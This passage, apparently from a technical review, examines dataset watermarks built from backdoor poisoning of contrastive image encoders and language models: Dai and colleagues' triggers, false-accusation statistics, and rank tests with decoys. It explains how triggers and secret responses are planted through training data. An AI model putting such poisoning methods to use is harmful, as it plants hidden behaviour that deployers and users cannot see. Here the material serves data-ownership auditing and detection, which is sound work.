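When the test counts every pair, $t$ grows in proportion to the number of pictures, so an owner who tests ten times as many pictures can detect a rise a tenth as large. The average rise for CTRL on CIFAR-10 is 0.0033, and at that size about 150 pictures would be enough to accuse a model.

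### More pictures cannot replace more encoders

Testing with more pictures makes the measurement more precise, which makes false accusations more likely. With enough pictures, the test accuses every encoder whose true change in similarity is above zero and clears every encoder whose true change is below zero. The rate of false accusations then approaches the share of innocent encoders whose true change is positive, whatever the cutoff. In Dai and colleagues' data for CTRL, that share would be about 11 in 12 on CIFAR-10 and 3 in 12 on ImageNet-100, although some of the changes are so close to zero that their signs could be chance.

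An owner who wants to know how often innocent encoders react needs to test a sample of them. Suppose that a suspect shows a rise of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 with CTRL's ripple. With all pairs of 1,000 pictures and a spread of 0.15, the standard error is 0.0003, so $t$ is about 17 and the p-value is tiny. But the 12 independent encoders showed an average rise of 0.0033, with a standard deviation of 0.0037. The suspect's rise is not unusual by comparison, since it is less than half a standard deviation above their average and three of the 12 reacted more strongly.

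The standard error of 0.0003 measures how precisely the owner has measured this one encoder. The 0.0037 measures how much encoders that never saw the dataset differ from one another, and using more test pictures neither reduces that variation nor helps the owner estimate it.

Carlini and Terzis avoided part of this problem when measuring how well their backdoors worked. They divided the rise in similarity by the spread of clean similarities and left out the number of pairs, so the score doesn't grow with the test set. For the suspect above, it would be about 0.03 whether the test used 100 pictures or 100,000. They also trained eight models for each setting, because results can vary widely between training runs. With the same backdoor, a design with 5 million parameters sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. An owner who trained only one reference encoder of that design could not have predicted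 how the next one would react.

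## Can backdoor poisoning be made into a workable watermark for contrastive learning?

Backdoor poisoning can be made into a partly workable watermark for contrastive learning. Dai and colleagues turned four backdoor attacks into watermarks. Two of them, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, caused a much stronger reaction in exposed encoders than in independent ones trained with the same method. They conclude that the approach is feasible. But in their own data, using the margins they recommend often means either accusing some independent encoders or missing some exposed ones. They also left out the independent encoders that an owner is most likely to accuse.

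### Which attacks suit a dataset owner

Dai and colleagues began with six attacks that alter only the training images, since an owner cannot control how a developer trains. They assumed that the owner can recognise a small set of images from one class, and marked truck images making up 1% of CIFAR-10. They then pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders for 600 epochs with each of four contrastive methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam.

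Two of the attacks, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, never did better than chance. Both combine two things in one image, such as a trigger and an object from the chosen class, and rely on random cropping to separate them into two crops that training then matches. Dai and colleagues think they failed because the attacks need a class that is otherwise absent from the pre-training data, whereas CIFAR-10 contains many clean images of trucks. The attacks also require knowing what task the encoder will be used for, which a dataset owner can't know.

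The other four do not need this. The table shows how often their triggers made a classifier predict "truck" (or the marked class in ImageNet-100) and how closely the marked images resemble the originals, measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

| Trigger | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet-100 | Resemblance, CIFAR-10 | Resemblance, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
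| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | Near chance | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| CTRL | 10–98% | Near chance | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BLTO | 91–93% | About 10 points lower | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Noisy Alignment | 88–100% | 85–100% | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Noisy Alignment is the strongest attack but, because it publishes collages, also the easiest to spot and remove.

Dai and colleagues argue that a watermark doesn't need a high success rate, because a trigger can make embeddings more similar without changing a classifier's answer. Results with the SSL-Backdoor patch support this. With MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the patch fooled the classifier only about 13% of the time, but it raised the similarity of the exposed encoder's embeddings by 0.054, compared with 0.022 to 0.024 for the three independent MoCo v2 encoders.

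The marked data did little harm to the encoders. On CIFAR-10, classifiers built on watermarked encoders were within 1.6 percentage points in accuracy of those built on clean ones. The one large loss came from the SSL-Backdoor patch with SimSiam on ImageNet-100, where accuracy after training on labelled data fell from 48.6% to 40.5%. The clean ImageNet-100 encoders scored only 32% to 51%, so the effects on quality and on the watermark might be different for a well-trained encoder that a company sells.

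### The same comparison, with a margin

Dai and colleagues run the same similarity test as Xie and colleagues, on clean images from classes other than the marked one and a triggered copy of each. The new part is a margin, $\tau$. If $S$ is the average similarity among the clean images and $S'$ the average among the triggered ones, the owner asks whether

$$\Delta = S' - S$$

is significantly larger than $\tau$.

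Dai and colleagues also apply the formula to suspects that sell only a classifier's answers. If the classifier returns probabilities, the owner compares the lists of probabilities as if they were embeddings. If it returns only a label, the similarity of two answers is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, so $S$ is the share of pairs with matching labels.

Suppose the clean images come equally from nine classes and the classifier classifies them all correctly. About one pair in nine matches, so $S$ is 0.11. If the trigger then changes half of the predictions to "truck" and leaves the rest spread evenly over the nine classes, the share of matching pairs is $0.5^2 + 9 \times (0.5/9)^2$, or 0.28, and $\Delta$ is 0.17.

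### How exposed encoders reacted

The table gives $\Delta$, computed from embeddings, for each exposed encoder and the highest $\Delta$ among the 12 independent encoders tested with the same trigger.

| Trigger | Protected dataset | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | Highest independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 0.315 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.011 |
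| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.044 |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.378 | 0.103 |
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 0.217 | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.119 |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 0.283 | 0.144 | 0.514 | 0.599 | 0.047 |

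All four triggers left a visible signal on CIFAR-10, except for CTRL on MoCo v2, but only BLTO and Noisy Alignment did so on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues say the patch fails entirely there. The exposed encoders still reacted more than the independent ones in 47 of the 48 possible pairs, but the differences are too small to be much use to an owner.

Among the exposed encoders, the one trained with MoCo v2 reacted least in seven of the eight rows, which makes it hard to choose a single margin. For BLTO on ImageNet-100, the exposed MoCo v2 encoder has a $\Delta$ of 0.110, but an independent SimCLR encoder has 0.119. Among encoders trained with the same method, BLTO's exposed encoder reacted at least 1.8 times as strongly as any independent one, and Noisy Alignment's reacted at least 3.3 times as strongly. An owner who knew the suspect's training method could therefore distinguish exposed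 from independent encoders in this experiment, but Dai and colleagues assume that the owner usually doesn't know it.

### Does the margin stop the false accusations?

The margin greatly reduces false accusations, but a margin large enough to remove them all also makes the test miss many exposed encoders. Without a margin, given enough test images, the test would accuse 68 of the 72 independent encoders in the six combinations for which Dai and colleagues recommend one. The next table counts an encoder as accused if its $\Delta$ is above the margin, as their significance test effectively does when the owner sends many images. Each combination has 4 exposed and 12 independent encoders.

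| Trigger and dataset | Recommended margin | Exposed encoders caught, at the low and high end | Independent encoders accused, at the low and high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.04–0.06 | 4, 3 | 4, 0 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.04–0.06 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 0.10–0.14 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.10–0.14 | 4, 3 | 1, 0 |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100 | 0.10–0.12 | 4, 3 | 3, 0 |
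| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 0.10–0.14 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Total** | | **22, 16 of 24** | **8, 0 of 72** |

Only Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100 gives correct results throughout its recommended range. For BLTO on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues say that detection from embeddings stays perfect up to a margin of about 0.14, but all four exposed encoders in their table have values below that. The 0.14 figure matches the results from classifier probabilities, where the lowest value for an exposed encoder is 0.140. With embeddings, a margin between 0.044 and 0.074 would have given perfect detection.

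But that margin would not carry over to another dataset. In the ImageNet-100 test of BLTO, a margin of 0.05 would lead the owner to accuse 7 of the 12 independent encoders. Dai and colleagues advise choosing the margin by trigger, dataset and type of output, but the owner can only do that by training encoders to compare.

They also chose the margins using the same encoders they tested them on, which tends to make margins look better than they would on new suspects. With groups this small, clearing all 12 independent encoders is consistent with a false accusation rate as high as 22%, and catching all 4 exposed encoders is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

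Classifier probabilities sometimes worked better than embeddings, and separated the two groups perfectly for BLTO on CIFAR-10 and for Noisy Alignment on both datasets. Labels alone gave much worse results, which are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. With Noisy Alignment and BYOL on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled nearly every triggered image a truck, so nearly every pair should match and $\Delta$ should be around 0.9. Dai and colleagues report 0.243, and for MoCo v2, where the trigger succeeded at least 88% of the time, they report −0.211. Perhaps they measured success and similarity on different classifiers. One of the probability results, −3.54, must be a misprint, because two average cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2.

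### The controls that are missing

When CIFAR-10 was the protected dataset, the independent encoders had trained on ImageNet-100, STL-10 or ImageNette. Like Xie and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did not test an encoder trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, so training on the images themselves, rather than on the watermark, could explain part of the difference. They had suitable encoders, because they trained clean ones on both protected datasets to check that the watermarks did not reduce accuracy.

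This matters most for BLTO, the trigger they recommend to owners who want a hard-to-see watermark. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that even clean CIFAR-10 encoders treat BLTO's pattern as similar to the target class. Images that carry the pattern will therefore probably have similar embeddings. If so, the test would flag a developer who trained on unmarked pictures much like the owner's.

Dai and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger raised similarity by an average of 0.031 in encoders trained on STL-10, whose pictures are similar, and by 0.015 in those trained on ImageNette.

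Familiarity is a less likely explanation for Noisy Alignment, because its patch was not optimised to look like the target class. On ImageNet-100, the exposed encoders in the SSL-Backdoor experiment had seen the same photographs, but their similarity rose by less than 0.01, compared with 0.14 to 0.60 for Noisy Alignment. The patches differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests that the encoders did learn the Noisy Alignment trigger.

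Dai and colleagues trained every exposed encoder on the watermarked dataset alone. A developer who mixed that dataset into a scrape ten times as large would reduce the share of marked images from 1% to about 0.1%, and they did not test any such mixture. They also used only ResNet-18 encoders, whereas most of the false accusations in Xie and colleagues' study were against VGG16 encoders.

Dai and colleagues also did not run a control with a different trigger, although their argument for watermarks over fingerprints depends on only the owner knowing the trigger. The trigger may not stay secret for long, because anyone who finds a few Noisy Alignment collages in the published data can cut out the patch and use it.

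### What happens after fine-tuning

Buyers often adapt an encoder to their own task. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked CIFAR-10 encoders on clean labelled images from STL-10 and ImageNette, then repeated the test on the resulting classifiers' probabilities.

CTRL's signal mostly faded. For SimCLR, its $\Delta$ fell from 0.31 to 0.10 on STL-10 and 0.12 on ImageNette. Noisy Alignment's $\Delta$ stayed between 0.28 and 0.83. BLTO's $\Delta$ rose in all eight cases, including from 0.17 to 0.33 for SimCLR on ImageNette. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes details of the old data from the encoder but leaves the watermark, which BLTO ties closely to the features of the marked class.

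The change of task may account for some of the rise. Even with the simple SSL-Backdoor patch, which has no such tie, $\Delta$ at least tripled after fine-tuning on ImageNette for three of the four training methods. A new classifier might well give similar answers to any images that carry the same odd pattern. Testing this would require fine-tuning independent encoders on the same tasks, but Dai and colleagues report results only for exposed ones. The experiment therefore shows that the reaction to BLTO and Noisy Alignment survives fine-tuning, but not how often the test would give a false positive on a fine-tuned independent encoder.

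### A watermark without a shared trigger

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) marked unlabelled images and detected their use in SimCLR encoders. But in February 2025, Xie and colleagues wrote that no watermark-based ownership test existed for pre-trained encoders, which is why they adapted CTRL. Dai and colleagues likewise describe the existing work on contrastive learning as fingerprinting.

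Their method plants a different faint pattern in each image, so it needs neither labels nor a group of images from one class:

1. For each image $x$, the owner computes a pattern $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. A standard image network helps to choose a pattern that makes $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$ look as different as possible to a neural network.
2. The owner publishes one of the two versions, chosen at random, and keeps the other secret.
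3. To test an encoder, the owner makes 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each version and checks which version's copies have more similar embeddings. An encoder tends to give more similar embeddings to copies of an image it trained on.
4. The owner counts how often the published version wins. If it wins much more than half the time, the owner concludes that the encoder trained on the published images.

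An independent encoder will react to these patterns too, but it should not systematically favour the published version, because the owner chose that version at random. The shared pattern that makes clean encoders fail the similarity test is therefore not a problem here.

Huang and colleagues marked 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained ResNet-18 encoders using SimCLR with blurring and set the test to allow at most a 5% chance of a false accusation. The test detected 19 of 20 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and all 20 on each of the other two datasets. They report encoder results only for encoders trained on marked data, so the 5% limit rests on the test's design, not on a measured rate of false accusations.

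The test needs many marked images and many queries. For CIFAR-10, the owner had to check about 3,560 of the 5,000 marked images on average to reach a conclusion. With 64 copies of both versions of each image, that is roughly 456,000 queries, or about $680 at the $1.50 per thousand that Huang and colleagues quote for commercial image services. TinyImageNet takes about a million queries. The test used more than 70% of the marked images even when they made up a tenth of the training data, so an owner whose images are a much smaller part of a developer's collection would probably get no result. Detection also became less reliable when the researchers trained the encoder for fewer epochs, which reduced its accuracy only modestly.

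Other researchers have built marks for unlabelled data that trains generative models:

- **Text:** Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They detected the mark in fine-tuned language models even when marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) covers pre-training, and trains a language model to give a secret response that never appears in its training text.
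- **Images:** *SpectralCanary* (2026) plants faint low-frequency patterns in the pictures used to adapt image generators. Its experiments compare one model trained on marked pictures with one trained on clean pictures in each setting, so they can't show how much clean models differ from one another.

All three depend on the text or images a model generates. An encoder generates neither, so the owner of an image collection can't apply any of the three directly to an encoder.

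## What would make the p-value a true bound on false accusations?

A p-value limits false accusations only if the calculation reflects how an innocent suspect model would behave, and the encoder tests described so far assume this without checking. The owner can avoid the assumption by drawing the trigger at random from a known set and later checking whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it than to others from the same set. The chance of a false accusation then depends on the random draw, whatever the suspect trained on. Researchers have built such tests for image classifiers and language models, and they could be adapted for encoders.

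### Why the owner can't measure the error rate directly

As Zhang and colleagues argue, the owner needs to know how the suspect model would have behaved without the owner's data. To measure that, the owner would have to train the same model many times without the data and count the positive results. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and they probably couldn't afford the training runs.

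Many researchers use an easier substitute and run the test on other items that the model certainly never trained on, such as articles published after its training date. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this fails. Suppose a model has not trained on a particular article, and its error on that article is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. Its error on every other new article is always 1. A test that accuses the developer when the error is below 0.5 will accuse an innocent developer half of the time, but the owner will find no false accusations when checking the test on the other articles.

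The owner needed to know how models from other training runs would respond to this article, but measured how this model responds to other articles. Adding more test images to the encoder test is a similar mistake.

### How a random draw solves the problem

The owner can avoid the extra training runs by choosing the planted item at random. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later ranks the real number and the other possible numbers by the model's error on each. If the publisher accuses the developer only when the real number is among the 1% with the lowest errors, it will accuse an innocent developer at most 1% of the time.

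In general, if there are $N$ candidates and the owner accuses when the real one is among the top $k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{accusation} \mid \text{the model did not train on the item}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If we rank all $N$ candidates by how strongly an innocent model reacts to them, at most $k$ can be in the top $k$ places. The owner drew the real candidate at random, and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that the real one is in the top $k$ is at most $k/N$. This is true of every innocent model, so the owner doesn't need to know how the developer trained the suspect model.

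In the example with the unlucky article, the model still reacts oddly to one item. But if the owner drew the item from 1,000 candidates, the chance of drawing that one was only 1 in 1,000.

One of the two conditions for the bound is that the owner draws the item at random, with every candidate equally likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts fails this condition, because the final version is usually better written, which might make it more predictable to a model.

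The draw must also have no effect on a model that didn't train on the item. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still rate "Harry Potter" as more likely than the other names, because the name appears throughout Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. A faint ripple in a photograph is unlikely to spread that way, but other people might add the same ripple to their own images. CTRL's default frequencies are public, so an encoder could have learned them from someone else's watermarked or poisoned dataset.

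### A rank test for encoders

The procedure below is a proposal for applying the lemma to encoders. The studies described later in this section tested the idea on other kinds of models.

1. Define a family of triggers. With CTRL's method, for example, each trigger could strengthen two out of 200 colour waves, which gives 19,900 possible triggers.
2. Draw one trigger at random. Before releasing the dataset, record the trigger, the family, the test images and the scoring formula in a form that the owner can't change later. The owner could publish a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short code that reveals nothing about the record but would not match an altered version. The record should include a long random number, or anyone could find the trigger by hashing all 19,900 possibilities.
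3. Plant the trigger in images of one class and release the dataset.
4. To test a suspect, draw $m$ other triggers from the family at random. These are the decoys, which the owner has never released.
5. Add each of the $m+1$ triggers to copies of the same clean images, at the same strength, and send all the copies to the suspect encoder. For each trigger, calculate the average similarity between the embeddings.
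6. Count the decoys that score at least as high as the real trigger, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys scoring at least as high}}{m+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator stands for the real trigger, which is one of the $m+1$ candidates. Without it, an owner whose trigger beat every decoy would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

With 999 decoys, there are 1,000 triggers including the real one. If the real trigger scores highest, $p$ is 1/1000, or 0.001. If 12 decoys score at least as high, $p$ is 0.013. An owner using the usual cutoff of 0.05 can accuse if up to 49 decoys match or beat the real trigger. For an innocent encoder, the real trigger is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it ranks in the top 50 at most 5% of the time.

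Sending more images makes each score more precise but doesn't by itself lower the p-value, which can't go below 0.001 with 999 decoys. It doesn't matter that pairs of images overlap, because the test doesn't need a standard error. The similarity of the clean images doesn't affect the p-value either, since it is the same for all 1,000 triggers.

Testing the real trigger and 999 decoys on 100 images each would take 100,000 queries, which would cost about $150 at the price that Huang, Gong and Reiter quote. With 19 decoys it would cost $3, but the real trigger would have to beat every decoy to get a p-value of 0.05. The decoys also hide the real trigger, because the developer can't tell which pattern the owner planted.

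### Why a strong reaction is no longer enough

These invented results show how the test would treat four encoders:

| Suspect | Rise in similarity from the real trigger | Decoys at least as high (of 999) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, reacts slightly to most ripples | 0.005 | 412 | 0.413 |
| Independent, reacts strongly to most ripples | 0.300 | 537 | 0.538 |
| Exposed, learned the planted ripple | 0.120 | 0 | 0.001 |
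| Exposed, learned to react to any ripple | 0.120 | 85 | 0.086 |

The similarity test that Xie and colleagues used would probably accuse all four, given enough images. The rank test instead checks whether the suspect treats the real trigger differently from the decoys. The second encoder's reaction is the largest in the table, but it is no evidence against the developer because the encoder reacts just as much to decoy patterns that nobody has published.

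A rank test also removes the need for a margin, which can make a test miss exposed encoders that react weakly. Each encoder is its own control, so a rise of 0.01 is enough if the decoys produce 0.002.

The fourth encoder shows the main weakness. If training on one ripple makes an encoder sensitive to all ripples, the decoys' scores will rise with the real trigger's and the owner will miss the exposure. This probably happens to some extent, as it did with the untargeted watermark for classifiers. A more varied family of triggers should help. Leaving out decoys that share a wave with the real trigger should also help, provided the owner builds that rule into the family in advance. For example, the owner could split the 200 waves into 100 fixed pairs, although that would leave only 99 decoys.

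The test also can't detect a watermark that the encoder never learned, so CTRL would still be a poor choice for large pictures.

### When the decoys are not a fair comparison

The formula gives a p-value for any set of decoys, but the bound holds only if the real trigger could just as easily have been one of them, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose an owner plants BLTO's trigger and uses random noise patterns as decoys. Even clean encoders link BLTO's trigger to the target class, so it would probably beat the noise on nearly every encoder. The owner would then report a p-value of 0.001 for developers who never used the data. The owner could get fair decoys by rerunning the whole BLTO procedure with new random choices, which means training a generator for each decoy.

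A subtler mistake is to choose among triggers after drawing them. An owner who wants a stronger watermark might draw 20 triggers, try them on a spare encoder and keep the one with the strongest effect. If triggers rank in the same order on the suspect as on the spare encoder, the best of 20 has a 64% chance of ranking in the top 5% even if the suspect is innocent. The owner could fix this by making each decoy the best of 20 draws too. An owner who chose a trigger because it was hard to see could make the opposite mistake and compare it with bolder decoys, which would hide real exposure.

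Using too few decoys is another problem. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) criticises the way Wenger and colleagues estimate false accusations, which is to compare marks that the model never trained on. Two such marks will usually affect a model differently, so one will score higher than the other, and this doesn't show how to keep false accusations below a chosen low rate. Under the formula, the smallest possible p-value with a single decoy is 0.5.

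The test by Huang, Gong and Reiter also compares each published image with only one alternative, but it gets around this limit by repeating the random choice for thousands of images. *RepoMark* (2025) does something similar for code. The owner writes several versions of each file that do the same thing and publishes one at random. To test a language model, the owner ranks the versions of each file by the model's error, lowest first, and adds up the ranks of the published ones. Suppose there are 100 files with four versions each. For a model that wasn't trained on the published code, each published version is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so the sum should be about 250, with a standard deviation of 11. A sum of 220 or less would come up less than once in 200 tries.

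### Random labels for image classifiers

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, apply the random draw to classifiers. They object that nobody has shown that an honest model satisfies the null hypothesis of a backdoor watermark, and they replace the trigger with keys. A key is an image of pure random noise together with a label that the owner draws at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The owner wants a classifier that trains on the dataset to give each noise image its secret label. It works like this:

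1. Train a classifier on the original dataset.
2. For each key, take some ordinary images that already have the key's label.
3. Change each of these images slightly, by at most 16 steps out of 255 per pixel, so that training on them pushes the classifier in the same direction as training on the key would.
4. Publish the dataset with these images in it and keep the keys secret.
5. Send the noise images to the suspect and count how many times the secret label is among its ten most likely answers.

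An innocent classifier has a 10 in 1,000 chance of including any one secret label in its top ten, so the number of hits among ten keys follows a binomial distribution. The probability of one or more hits is 0.096, of two or more 0.004, and of three or more 0.0001. These probabilities hold even if the classifier has a strong bias, such as labelling every noise image a jellyfish, because it scores a hit only if the owner happened to draw one of its top ten labels.

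Bouaziz and colleagues changed 0.1% of the ImageNet training images and trained four suspects in each setting. The last column gives the p-value that an owner would get from one suspect with a typical number of hits:

| Owner's test classifier and the suspect | Average hits out of 10 | p-value for one suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, same alterations to the images in training | 8.75 | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ or less |
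| Same design, different alterations | 3.25 | 0.0001 |
| Different type of network, different alterations | 0.75–1.25 | 0.096 |

The method therefore works well if the owner guesses the suspect's design correctly, but fails if the guess is far off, as when the owner prepares the images with a ResNet and the developer trains a vision transformer. The suspects' accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. When the owner changed only 0.01% of the images, the suspects averaged half a hit, even if they had the same design as the owner's model. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test a developer who mixes the dataset with others.

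The reported p-values are smaller than those in the table because they combine the four suspects with Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests. But all four suspects are tested on the same random draw of keys. If a secret label happens to be one that models often give to noise, all four will hit it. For a ResNet-18 owner and two of the transformer designs, all four suspects scored exactly one hit. Fisher's method turns this into a p-value of 0.016, but one lucky label could explain all four hits, so the single-suspect p-value of 0.096 is safer.

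They also generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to teach. The keys are therefore no longer a purely random draw, and the selection might favour labels that classifiers already lean towards. The effect is probably small, but they don't report how many keys a classifier trained on clean data hits, which would have shown whether it is.

An encoder returns no labels, so the test doesn't transfer directly. An owner with images sorted into ten groups could try a variant with ten triggers, each randomly assigned to a different group. The score would measure how far each trigger moves other images towards its own group, and the decoys would be the other possible pairings of triggers and groups, of which there are about 3.6 million. A trigger that every encoder reacts to strongly would give the owner no advantage, because it appears in every pairing. This too is only a proposal, and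 it needs more labelled images than CTRL does.

### Secrets planted in text

*Winter Soldier* extends the same method to the pre-training of language models. The owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens (words or pieces of words), then writes passages that teach the response without containing it. To test a model, the owner enters the prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's 20 most likely choices. If the model was not trained on the passages, each response token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among them, or about 1 in 2,500.

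Because a correct guess is so unlikely, the test needs only a few tokens. An innocent model tested on a single five-token response would get at least one token right only 0.2% of the time. The largest model in the experiments had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them planted. With four secret responses of five tokens each, the test gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. Unlike the tiny p-values of the similarity test, this one follows from the owner's random choices.

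The formula no longer gives a valid p-value when the developer's model splits text into tokens differently from the owner's, because tokens drawn uniformly from one vocabulary are not a uniform draw from another. In one experiment, such a model still got 59% of the secret response right on average. An early version of *Winter Soldier* also reports that an ordinary quality filter rated every planted passage as low quality, so a developer who cleans their data could remove the secret by accident.

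Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, hide the secret in readable text. They make up something, such as a dessert called Heritage Pie, and choose its attributes at random from lists of plausible options. Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then writes many different documents about it. The decoys are 1,000 control facts with other attributes, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey.

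Cui and colleagues added 1,000 such documents to 100 million tokens of ordinary text and continued training OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. Both models then assigned the planted fact a much higher probability than the control facts, with an error more than five standard deviations below the control average. After further training on trivia questions, the models named the right attributes 77% and 69% of the time, respectively, so an owner could run the test by asking questions, without seeing any probabilities.

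The p-values depend on the assumption that errors on the control facts follow a normal distribution. For OLMo-7B, this would give a p-value of about 5 in a billion. Ranking the planted fact among the 1,000 controls can't give a p-value below about 0.001, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so an owner in a dispute would do better to report the rank.

Unlike random noise, readable facts also carry the risk that people copy them. If the recipe were copied to other websites, an innocent model could learn it there, as with Harry Potter. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the text from visitors to a web page, which should make this less likely.

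### A test with a million decoys

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) runs a rank test on a much larger scale and checks whether its p-values are right. The owner uses a language model to paraphrase their documents. For each new token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the paraphraser strongly favours green tokens. A reader without the key sees ordinary text, but a model that trains on enough of it picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the marked documents and counts how often its top guess for the next token is green.

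An ordinary formula would treat every guess as a coin toss that comes up green half the time. In trial runs, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this assumption could fail, because a particular model, set of documents and key can interact. They replaced it with an empirical null, a distribution of scores that they measured instead of assuming. They scored the suspect with the real key and 999,999 random keys, then divided the real key's rank by a million. This is the same formula as in the proposal for encoders, with the random keys as decoys.

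For each model trained on marked documents, they also trained a twin on the unparaphrased versions of the same documents, then tested the twin with the real key. The twin trained on the same content without the watermark, so a positive result on it is a false accusation, even though it is as familiar with that content as the exposed model is. The encoder studies lacked this control.

Over many keys, the p-values of the twins were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the test is valid. But in one experiment with only two keys, one key consistently scored higher than the other on twins that had never trained on marked text. The same key scored high again when Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B. When they trained a model of the same design from scratch, there was little or no difference between the keys. They conclude that a key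 can happen to suit what a pre-trained model has already learned, and that an owner's false accusation rate could then exceed the p-value.

This is compatible with the lemma, which limits the errors across all the keys the owner could have drawn, but not the errors of a particular key across many suspects. If every encoder ranked triggers in the same order, 5% of owners would draw a trigger from the top 5% and accuse every innocent developer they tested, while the other 95% would accuse none. The average false accusation rate would still be 5%. An owner who tests a single suspect can rely on the bound, but one who tests 20 suspects with the same trigger shouldn't treat the results as independent evidence. Planting several independently drawn triggers would make such an unlucky draw much rarer.

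Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to look for "quiet" keys, which score normally on representative models. To keep the bound valid, an owner should screen the whole family of keys first, then draw both the real key and the decoys from those that pass.

The test documents may cause part of the problem, because the test scores every key, real or random, on text that the paraphraser wrote with the real key. When an innocent model correctly predicts the next token of such a document, that token is usually green under the real key, which gives that key an advantage. The twins' evenly spread p-values suggest that this effect is small on average. The encoder test would avoid it, because the owner adds each trigger to a separate copy of the same clean images.

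### Why only heavy exposure gave a clear signal

The largest experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues used about 10.5 billion training tokens. The marked documents made up about half a million tokens, and the models went through them between one and 16 times. The table gives the range of typical p-values over the different schedules for inserting the documents:

| Passes over the marked text | Share of all training tokens | Trained from scratch | Continued from Qwen3-1.7B |
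|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.15–0.40 | 0.05–0.14 |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.03–0.11 | 0.02–0.05 |
| 8 | 0.038% | 0.0001–0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.077% | 0.000001 | 0.0002–0.007 |

The 0.000001 in the last row is the smallest p-value possible with a million keys. After a single pass, the exposed models were no easier to identify than their twins. The column for continued training also makes the results look better than they are, because it includes the key that scored high on clean models. With eight passes, the typical p-value was 0.02, but the AUROC for telling exposed models from twins was only 0.75, based on two models of each kind.

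The likely reason is that the watermark is a slight preference spread over a huge number of two-token contexts. Most of these contexts are rare, and at one pass there are 20,000 ordinary tokens for each marked one, so the model has little chance to learn the preference. Repetition helps. The predictions of a model already trained on a lot of ordinary text are probably also harder to change, which would explain why continued training weakened the signal.

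The signal also depends on how the owner presents the documents to the model. The developer joins documents into long blocks for training, and the signal was much stronger when the researchers tested the model on exactly the same blocks. For a model trained from scratch for eight passes, the p-value fell from around $10^{-4}$ to an extrapolated value below $10^{-30}$. A real owner doesn't know how the developer joined the documents.

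Many developers remove duplicates, so a model may see an owner's data only once. The situation is a little better for encoders, because contrastive pre-training usually goes through an image collection hundreds of times. But marked images would still be a tiny share of a large scrape, and the random draw guarantees few false accusations without making the watermark easier to detect.

### Training reference encoders instead

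An owner could also keep a fixed trigger and compare the suspect with other encoders. This means training $m$ reference encoders without the dataset, measuring how each one reacts to the trigger, and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference encoders reacting at least as strongly}}{m+1}$$

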